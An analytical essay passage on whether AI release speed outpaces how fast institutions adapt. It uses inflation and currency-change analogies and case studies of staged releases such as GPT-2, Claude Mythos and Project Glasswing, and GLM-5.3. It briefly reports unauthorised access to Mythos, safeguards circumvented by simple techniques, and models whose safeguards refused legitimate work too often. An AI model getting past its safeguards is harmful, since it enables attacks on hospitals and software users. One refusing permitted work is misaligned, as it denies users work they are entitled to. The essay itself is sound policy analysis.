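| Total | 80 | 32 (40%) | 120 | 28 (23%) |

AI users look almost twice as well prepared as non-users, though they have learned nothing from AI. Researchers could compare people in the same occupation, but the more ambitious ones might still be more likely both to try AI and to take courses.

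An experiment like those on inflation would avoid this problem. Researchers could recruit several thousand people who rarely use AI and randomly divide them into three groups. The first would get the strongest public model free for three months and some help trying it on their own work. The second would get a one-page description of what AI could do two years ago, what it can do now and what forecasters expect in a year. The third would get nothing until the study ended. A year later, the researchers would ask everyone what they expected of AI and check what they had done, such as taking a course or securing their accounts.

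If the first group prepared most, that would support Altman's view that people learn by using AI. If the second group prepared just as much, companies could give people much of the same warning without releasing anything. The description might even improve forecasts more, since it would include the trend, which a single product can't show. Anthropic (2026) launched a survey in April 2026 that covers, among other things, whether people's use of AI shapes their expectations. To find out whether using AI also leads people to prepare, researchers would have to include non-users in such a survey and ask respondents what they have done.

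## How fast change can come before institutions fall behind

People who know that a change is coming may still not have enough time to prepare for it. Economists have long disagreed about how much time an economy needs when a central bank wants to bring down high inflation. The bank can lower inflation over several years, or raise interest rates enough to end it within months. How much time people need depends largely on how long they have to live with decisions they made before the change, such as a hospital's choice of records system or a student's choice of degree.

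### Overlapping contracts

Suppose prices and wages are both rising by 8 percent a year and the central bank wants 2 percent. Every worker has a three-year contract with a yearly rise of 8 percent, and a third of the contracts expire each year. The bank announces its goal today and everyone believes it, so each new contract has a yearly rise of 2 percent.

| Years since the announcement | Contracts renewed | Average wage rise |
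| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 8% |
| 1 | A third | 6% |
| 2 | Two thirds | 4% |
| 3 | All | 2% |

If a central bank forces inflation down to 2 percent within a year, employers bound by earlier wage contracts will still have to raise wages by 6 percent on average, and many will lay people off. If it instead announces that inflation will be 6 percent after one year, 4 after two and 2 after three, prices and wages can slow down together. The economist John Taylor made this case in 1983 with a more detailed model, in which reducing inflation quickly lowers output but reducing it slowly doesn't. In practice even three years might be too short, because workers whose contracts are renewed first may refuse a 2 percent raise while their colleagues are still getting 8.

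Fischer also concluded in *Contracts, Credibility, and Disinflation* that a central bank can't end inflation immediately without economic harm if workers have long contracts. Even an employer who fully believes the bank will end inflation still has to pay the wages she agreed to two years ago.

In *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, Thomas Sargent (1982) studied how Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany stopped their runaway inflations after the First World War. He disagreed with prominent economists of his day, who believed that inflation had a momentum of its own. He thought that a government could end inflation quickly and with little lost output by changing its policies so sharply that people stopped expecting inflation. A gradual plan, by contrast, gives people years to wonder whether the government will abandon it.

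Marshall Steinbaum, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, called Sargent's account "terrible history and questionable economics". Even if Sargent was right about those four countries, they are a poor guide to ordinary inflation. German prices were doubling every few days in late 1923. Nobody signs a three-year wage contract in those conditions, so the obstacle Taylor described had mostly disappeared before the government acted.

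### What disinflation costs

Ball (1994), in *What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?*, tested the two views on a larger number of more ordinary cases. He measured the cost of each disinflation by its sacrifice ratio:

sacrifice ratio = total output lost, in percent of a year's output ÷ fall in inflation, in percentage points

Gregory Mankiw had earlier calculated a sacrifice ratio for the US between 1981 and 1985, when Paul Volcker was chairman of the Fed and inflation fell by 6.7 points. He took 6 percent as the normal rate of unemployment and added up the excess over that rate for each year from 1982 to 1985, for a total of 9.5 points. A point of extra unemployment for a year goes with a loss of about 2 percent of output, so the total loss was 19 percent of a year's output. Dividing 19 by 6.7 gives a sacrifice ratio of about 2.8. Ball's own method, which compares output with a trend line,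 gives 1.8 for the same period.

Ball found 28 disinflations in nine rich countries between 1960 and 1991, and 27 of them reduced output. Faster ones reduced it less. He estimates that lowering inflation by five points over five years loses 9 percent of a year's output, or 1.8 percent per point, while doing it in fifteen months loses 3.5 percent, or 0.7 percent per point.

He also found that Taylor was right about contracts. In a larger sample with cruder data, the estimated ratio was 1.3 in countries where wage agreements lasted three years and 0.6 where they lasted a year or less, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Long contracts did seem to make disinflation more harmful, but doing it slowly didn't seem to help.

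The result about speed could partly reflect changes in oil prices. If the price of oil happens to fall during a disinflation, inflation drops faster and less output is lost, so fast disinflations seem less harmful for reasons unrelated to policy. Ball compared episodes before and after 1972, when such shocks became more common, and found no sign that they explained his result. But speed accounted for only 18 percent of the variation between his 28 cases. Neely and Waller (1996), in *A Benefit Cost Analysis of Disinflation*, showed that his estimates were "very fragile to minor changes in technique". A later study of countries around the world, *Determinants of the Sacrifice Ratio*, found that speed was the most important influence in the mostly rich countries of the OECD but had no effect elsewhere.

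Ball's evidence is a good reason not to assume that slower change is always gentler, but it doesn't support releasing AI models faster. A disinflation ends when inflation reaches 2 percent, and people can then renew their contracts and stop adjusting, so a faster disinflation is also a shorter one. AI development has no such endpoint, so releasing one model sooner only brings forward the next. The finding about contracts applies more easily to AI, because it suggests that a society can make change less disruptive by shortening the time its institutions need to respond.

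### The rate rises of 2022 and 2023

The Fed's most recent disinflation appears to have done even less economic damage than Ball's estimates would suggest. As the Fed raised interest rates in steps of up to 75 basis points, consumer price inflation fell from 9.1 percent in June 2022 to 3 percent a year later. Unemployment stayed below 4 percent throughout, so on those figures the sacrifice ratio was close to zero.

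This was also the kind of case that worried Ball. Post-pandemic shortages were easing and energy prices were falling, so inflation would have come down somewhat without the Fed. People also had not had years to get used to high inflation, as they had by Volcker's time. The episode shows that an economy can survive very large rate increases, but it is weak evidence that their size limited the damage.

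Some losses were much larger than the average. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. Those bonds lost value as the Fed raised rates. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced it had lost $1.8 billion selling some of them. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

The Fed had been raising rates for almost a year when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank could have sold its bonds after the first small rise, but it would have had to admit a loss, and each further rise made the loss larger. A hospital with outdated software is in a similar position if every new AI model makes the software more dangerous to keep while the hospital still has years left on its supplier contract. The country as a whole may be adapting well while the institutions with the longest commitments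 get into trouble.

### Two changes of banknotes

Some governments have replaced their currencies with almost no notice, while others have given years of it. On the evening of November 8, 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up 86 percent of the cash in circulation, would stop being legal tender at midnight. The government gave no warning because it wanted to surprise people who were hiding untaxed money. It took months to supply enough new notes.

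The economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and his colleagues compared districts that got new notes quickly with districts that had to wait. Employment and economic activity, measured by surveys and nighttime light, fell further where cash was scarcer. They estimated that the policy reduced India's economic growth by at least 2 percentage points in that quarter, and that the effect faded over the following months. People in the worst-hit districts also took up cards and electronic wallets faster. A shock can force people to adapt quickly, but it harms those who depend on the old system in the meantime.

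Twelve European countries replaced their cash on January 1, 2002, with hardly any disruption. Their leaders had agreed on the timetable in December 1995. Exchange rates had been fixed since 1999, and banks began receiving the new notes four months early. By January 3, 96 percent of cash machines in the euro area were dispensing euros, and within a week people were using them for more than half of all cash payments.

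These countries were richer than India and had more bank branches and cash machines, so advance notice can't explain the whole difference. But much of India's trouble came from a shortage of new notes, and a government that doesn't have to keep its plan secret can print them beforehand.

The euro changeover is the strongest example of advance notice, and AI companies can't match it. A shopkeeper in 1999 knew the date of the changeover, the exchange rate and what she would have to change. In November 2025, OpenAI forecast the discoveries AI would make, and within a year the forecast was wrong about how important they would be. A company that announces the date of its next model without knowing what the model will be able to do gives much less notice than the euro's designers did.

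### When is the interval too short?

A simple calculation shows what an institution needs. Suppose AI improves by 12 points a year on some measure of capability, and a school system takes three years to change what it teaches. What it teaches today is then suited to the models of three years ago, and it is 36 points behind. In general,

gap = growth in capability per release × response time ÷ time between releases

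The next table compares two ways of releasing the same 12 points a year. The two-month response time for repairing software is close to the 63-day average mentioned earlier. The other response times are invented but plausible.

| Task | Response time | Gap with one release a year of 12 points | Gap with monthly releases of 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairing software | 2 months | 12 for two months, then 0 | Always 2 |
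| Hiring and training a specialist | 6 months | 12 for six months, then 0 | Always 6 |
| Changing what schools teach | 3 years | Always 36 | Always 36 |
| Passing a law and enforcing it | 5 years | Always 60 | Always 60 |

Releasing the same progress in smaller pieces doesn't change the average gap in any row. The team repairing software is 2 points behind on average either way. But with yearly releases it is 12 points behind for two months of each year, which is worse if harm rises faster than the gap. If harm grows with the square of the gap, as the loss from a miss does in Brainard's model, yearly releases harm this team six times as much as monthly ones. Schools and legislatures gain nothing from smaller steps, because they are always several years of progress behind.

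For slow institutions only the overall speed of progress matters. If a school system can cope with being 12 points behind, it needs

time between releases = growth per release × response time ÷ tolerable gap

or 1 × 36 ÷ 12, which is three months for each one-point release. Monthly releases would be three times too fast for it. A company could wait longer between releases, but the school system could also shorten its response time, for example by revising one subject each year instead of the whole curriculum every third year.

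Advance notice also reduces the gap, because people can start adapting early. If the school system knew a year ahead what the next models would do, it would be only two years, or 24 points, behind. With the euro, people had more notice than they needed, and the gap on the first day was almost zero.

No single number captures what AI can do, and many improvements don't require any response. A model that is better at proving theorems doesn't make a hospital's computers less safe unless it is also better at finding flaws in them. Institutions also don't need to respond to each model separately. A school can skip three versions and revise its lessons for the fourth. The calculation still helps distinguish a constant gap from a growing one. If AI improves by a steady 12 points a year and the school system takes three years to respond, the system stays 36 points behind. If the pace doubles and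 the response time stays the same, the gap grows to 72 points.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

Release dates alone aren't enough to tell how fast change can come before institutions fall behind. The average interval between major AI releases had shrunk to a little over three weeks by 2025, but companies might just have been splitting the same progress into smaller releases.

AI progress appears to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a broad capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before.

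METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Over the three years that the school system needs, threefold annual growth would make the tasks 27 times longer, and tenfold growth 1,000 times longer. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

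There may have been another acceleration in 2026. OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its base models, which have been through pretraining but no later training, predict passages from the company's own code. The error is measured as log-perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the models' error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

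In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposed a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once, in a model that its president, Greg Brockman, had described in similar terms. If so, the rapid improvement since February is partly a one-time catch-up and shouldn't be projected forward. That is reassuring about 2028, but less so for a hospital in 2026 that had to deal with two years of delayed progress in a few months.

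A fall in this error also doesn't translate directly into new abilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that the error doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability don't show the same break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

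Progress has clearly been faster since 2024, but nobody knows how much faster it became in 2026. METR's researchers are finding it harder to tell. The full title of a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, ends with "and are getting harder to measure". If specialists can't measure how much capability grows with each release, a school system can't work out how far behind it is.

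Pachocki has suggested a way to tie the speed of progress to response times. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would set limits based partly on this prediction error and wouldn't pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. This rule would slow progress whenever safety research fell behind. It doesn't take into account whether schools and hospitals are ready, so it would help them only by accident.

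### How firms are responding

Firms have adopted AI quickly but are changing slowly. The French central bank surveyed about 7,000 firms between late February and early April 2026. In *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises*, Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 percent of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in a limited or experimental way. Of the firms using it, 31 percent had noticed a productivity gain. The most common obstacle to doing more with AI, which 38 percent of firms named, was a lack of uses for it.

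The firms expected larger gains within three years and a moderate reduction in jobs. At the 2025 pace of about one major model every three weeks, the four leading AI companies would together release almost fifty more before these firms saw the effects they expected from the models they already had.

It is hard to say whether firms are falling further behind. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that generative AI accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of US work hours, a range that Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, cited in slides from 2025. In the tracker cited earlier, the figure was 6.3 percent in May 2026. If the two figures are comparable, use is growing fast, but capability may be growing faster.

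### Young workers

Employers can respond to AI much faster than the people they might have hired. A firm can stop recruiting junior programmers within a month, while a student needs years to train for a different job. Most Americans who finished a four-year degree in the summer of 2026 had started it before ChatGPT existed. Students resemble the workers in Taylor's example because about a quarter of them start a degree each year, while most of the rest are committed to an earlier choice.

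The clearest sign of trouble comes from the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used these records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations where AI could do the most, and grew by about 10 percent in the others. If the first group had kept pace, it would have 110 young workers for every 100 it had in 2022. It has 89, a shortfall of about 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier.

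Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to replace tasks, and overall employment held up.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap between exposed and less exposed occupations shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. The two groups had also sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records.

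Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no effect of AI on unemployment in this group. They used a national survey to look at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when many were seeking their first job. Unemployment was no higher than in earlier summers, and it hadn't risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added almost two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion.

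Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop has left an exposed occupation, but she isn't unemployed. She may earn less for years, and neither result would show it.

French records show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer workers also left their jobs, so firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms.

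If AI is responsible for even part of this, rapid change is mainly hurting people who had already chosen their training. Smaller releases wouldn't have helped them much, since they need several years to respond. Better forecasts in 2022 might have helped, if anyone could have made them.

### Does release set the pace?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people worry too much about how fast AI companies release models. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates the difference with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

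New technologies spread slowly because organizations have to change how they work. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they rearranged their buildings around many small motors. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so society can shape its effects at many points and needn't "fret as much" about the speed of development.

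In the French survey, most firms used AI but few had changed because of it, which fits this view well. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the calculation above overstates the danger for much of the economy. A new model can't put lawyers out of work until law firms adopt it, so what matters is how fast organizations adopt AI, and adoption slows on its own when they can't keep up.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow start doesn't prove AI will keep spreading like earlier technologies. Its effects may be gradual only at first. For example, a system that could do a lawyer's whole job might need much less reorganization than a tool that helps with part of it, because clients could use the system directly.

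Some harms are a more immediate problem because they need very few users. Suppose one person in a million would use a new model to attack a hospital. Releasing the model to the staff of twenty hospitals would almost certainly reach no attackers, but releasing it to 50 million people would reach about fifty on the first day, even if no firm had reorganized its work.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument for calm about misuse is instead that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download them, and they ended up mainly helping defenders. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that, in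 the early years of internet attacks, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites before defences caught up.

They doubt restricting access to models would gain more than a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by paying people to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They do think testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time.

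Those few months help some institutions a great deal and others hardly at all. An organization that can repair its software in two months could finish before the model is widely available, but a rural school district that has to wait for next year's budget to hire anyone could not. Kapoor and Narayanan blame much of this on slow government, since US agencies have accumulated so many procedures and points where someone can block a decision. They think resilience would work better than restrictions, but restrictions are tempting because limiting a few AI companies is easier than speeding up thousands of public bodies.

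## What was done with the time that staged AI releases bought

A few extra months help only if people use them. There are fairly detailed records of what researchers and software maintainers did while most people had no access to GPT-2 in 2019 or Claude Mythos in 2026. Several other staged releases have left much less evidence.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. The second version followed in May, the third in August and the largest in November. Meanwhile OpenAI gave four research organizations early access to larger versions. In May it published samples of text from all four versions so that anyone could try to build a program to detect it.

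Solaiman and colleagues collected the findings in OpenAI's report. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University used GPT-2 to continue a real New York Times article, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they were credible. Readers found the second version's stories credible about 66 percent of the time. The figure for the two largest versions was about 75 percent, close to that for real Times articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the gap between the third version and the largest was smaller than the gap between the second and third. OpenAI therefore had some evidence, before it released the largest version, that its stories would be only slightly more credible than the third's.

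OpenAI also built a detector that correctly classified text from the largest version about 95 percent of the time, and it published the code. At that accuracy, most of the text it flags can still be human-written if machine-written text is rare. Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 letters, GPT-2 wrote 100 of them, and the detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 of the machine-written letters and 495 that people wrote, so about five in six flags would be wrong. Solaiman and colleagues recommended also looking at the accounts behind a text, such as how many share an internet address.

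OpenAI monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Governments and skilled criminals would have been much harder to spot.

A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the model after talking to researchers. In August two students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that others could build one. Anyone who wanted a large model of this kind therefore waited about six months rather than nine.

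If OpenAI had released everything in February, it probably would not have caused much harm, since the people who talked openly about misusing GPT-2 lacked the skill to do it. Researchers used the delay to study credibility and detection, which they might otherwise have done after the release. It is much less clear that the public was reading more carefully by November.

OpenAI later called the delay "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 report, disputes OpenAI's account. He replied that many safety experts had appreciated the caution, given what people knew at the time.

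The 2019 report supports his view that this was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI planned to use what it learned from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones. OpenAI is right that little harm came of GPT-2, but that doesn't show that the delay was a mistake. A one-in-twenty chance of serious harm can justify waiting nine months, even though the wait will look unnecessary afterwards nineteen times out of twenty.

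### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, as versions of different sizes that anyone could download. Companies that run models on their own computers now usually stage a release by limiting who can use the model or what they can use it for. The forum post *Staged release* doubted that staging achieved much while each new model was only slightly better than the last. It predicted that staging would matter more once fairly small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible.

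Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, describes Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. By then Anthropic had been using the model for several weeks. It decided not to offer the model to the public and instead gave access to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain.

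The partners found flaws quickly. In an update on May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model.

### Did repairs keep up?

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 it had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

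By November the backlog was much larger. The figures below come from Anthropic's public records, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

| Stage | Number on November 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
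| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, compared the first number with the last and called the result "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Comparing the 217 fixes with the 5,087 reports is fairer, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. That comparison gives a repair rate of about 4 percent.

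Even that is probably too low. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Garrity had found 442 flaws in public catalogues that he could attribute to Anthropic. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed 629 repairs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). On that count, maintainers had fixed about one in eight reported flaws.

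People couldn't check the findings fast enough either. Between August 26 and November 2, outside reviewers checked 1,368 possible flaws, about 20 a day. In the eight weeks before November 2, Anthropic's models found more than 200 more a day. At 20 a day, the reviewers would need over four years to check the 31,590 still waiting, even if the models found nothing more.

In October, Anthropic acknowledged this bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) and offered maintainers a way around it. Projects that sign up get the results of regular scans without waiting for human review. That saves Anthropic's reviewers time but gives maintainers more to check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to decide on the other nine, according to VulnCheck.

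Organizations that own their code fixed many more flaws. Business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this largely to the customers fixing their own software instead of waiting for volunteers. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November. These counts mix serious and trivial problems, but the difference from 629 is large enough to suggest that paid staff and control of the code matter more than early warning alone.

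A patch also protects a hospital only once someone installs it, and none of these figures measures how many hospitals, banks or schools had installed the patches.

### Flaws don't stay secret

The longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find it. The number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 on September 8 to 1,670 on November 2. Garrity had warned in September that others would find the same flaws and fix them first. A maintainer who finds a flaw can fix it, but an attacker wouldn't report it.

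Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw. The deadline had been 90 days. From January 2027 it will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure. The main reason it gives is rediscovery, the risk that someone else finds the same flaw. A shorter deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry, but if they miss it, attackers learn about an unpatched flaw. Anthropic hadn't always kept to the old deadline, and when some serious flaws passed 90 days without publication, it gave their maintainers another 30.

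Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws that Garrity tracked, and he takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. He could be right. But Anthropic normally keeps a flaw secret until there is a patch or the deadline passes, so we would also expect few attacks if the programme was working.

### Who was left out

Anthropic chose its first partners mainly from companies whose software many others use. It added about 150 organizations in June and acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware hadn't been well represented until then. A hospital that ran Microsoft's software may have benefited anyway, because Microsoft was a partner. But a small supplier that wrote the hospital's patient-records system probably had no access for at least the first two months. Anthropic estimated that hundreds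 of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, partly because a tester who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. A board might also have noticed earlier that water companies and hospitals were missing from the partners, though choosing partners by committee could have used up some of the time that staged release bought.

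People can also get around access restrictions. Propelex, a security vendor, reported on its blog that a group on the chat service Discord had got into Mythos without permission during the preview.

### How soon others caught up

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps AISI has seen. By June a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

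OpenAI could still block users who tried to attack someone. The more important date for attackers was the day a company published the weights of a comparable model, because after that nobody could cut them off. The Chinese company Z.ai announced such a model, GLM-5.3, on August 14, and also staged its release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners got access. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. These were largely the people Glasswing had reached last. But two weeks was only about as long as maintainers needed, on average, to patch a single serious flaw.

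In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and so has a reason to stress the danger of Z.ai's models. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed ones.

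If GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos Preview, defenders had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights came out about three months later. It is only one company's model, but hospitals that relied on the forecast would have had less time than they expected.

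If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April instead of running Glasswing, attackers could have used it almost five months earlier, and Anthropic admitted that no company had safeguards strong enough to stop them. If it had kept the model to itself, defenders could still have used other tools, and Axios pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models. But the results from Firefox suggest that the work would have gone much more slowly. Glasswing probably gave large software companies a real head start and volunteer maintainers a much smaller one.

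### Fable, GPT-5.6 and Astra

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict how it answers some requests. Such safeguards limit certain uses for everyone instead of withholding the whole model from most people. They also block some legitimate work, and customers complained about frequent refusals. In September Anthropic released updated versions that it said would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often. Some users would also see about 60 percent fewer interruptions in cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Anthropic was about to go public, so it had a commercial reason to make its models less restrictive.

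In June the US government imposed a much broader restriction, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DataFunTalk's *Testing GLM‑5.2* describes the order as covering all foreign citizens, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The order kept the models from foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers. On June 16 Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, an earlier model than GLM-5.3, worldwide. According to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. People who lost access to Fable could therefore still get a weaker but capable model, without Anthropic's safeguards.

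If the government had not asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 that month, the company would presumably have offered the model to more customers at once. The first customers may have used their early access to fix software, but they may also have used it for ordinary work, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

OpenAI staged the release of its Astra model by function. In September it announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but to limit the strongest cybersecurity functions to trusted testers at first. It warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it. Compared with withholding the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, OpenAI's approach gives ordinary users most of the benefits sooner, but it depends more on the safeguards working, since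 anyone who gets around them has the full model.

Some of these restrictions now look permanent. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organizations register before using their best models for cybersecurity work. In October Anthropic moved the members of Glasswing into one of three standing levels of access for security professionals. Standing restrictions can keep most attackers from using a company's own model for years, but attackers can still use other developers' models.

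### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes the best model of the day from a fixed level of capability. Training the best model costs more and more, so governments can keep track of the few companies able to do it. But once a model reaches a given level, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on an expensive gaming computer a couple of years later. Keeping that level of capability from everyone would mean monitoring more and more people, with less and less success.

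She therefore proposed treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could use the time to help power companies rework their security, for example, or to plan how to recover from a large attack. Her idea suggests a simple rule for how much time a developer buys by holding a model back:

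time bought = the shorter of (how long the developer holds back, how long others take to release an equivalent)

| Model | How long the developer held back | How long others took | Time bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, largest version | 9 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No general release planned | About 5 months, if GLM-5.3 is equivalent | About 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 weights | 2 weeks | Longer | 2 weeks |

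Anthropic would have gained little by promising to withhold Mythos Preview for three years, because GLM-5.3 would have come out anyway. The rule assumes that the developer doesn't affect how fast its rivals move. If rivals hurry because they know a model like Mythos is possible, announcing it may shorten the time before they release their own.

People can also start preparing before a model exists, which is why Toner wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities as well as limited delays. There were some early signs of models' hacking ability. Anthropic notes that models' scores on one academic test of finding software flaws rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. A hospital supplier that followed those scores could have begun its repairs many months before Mythos Preview, even if it wasn't a partner.

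### Measured lags

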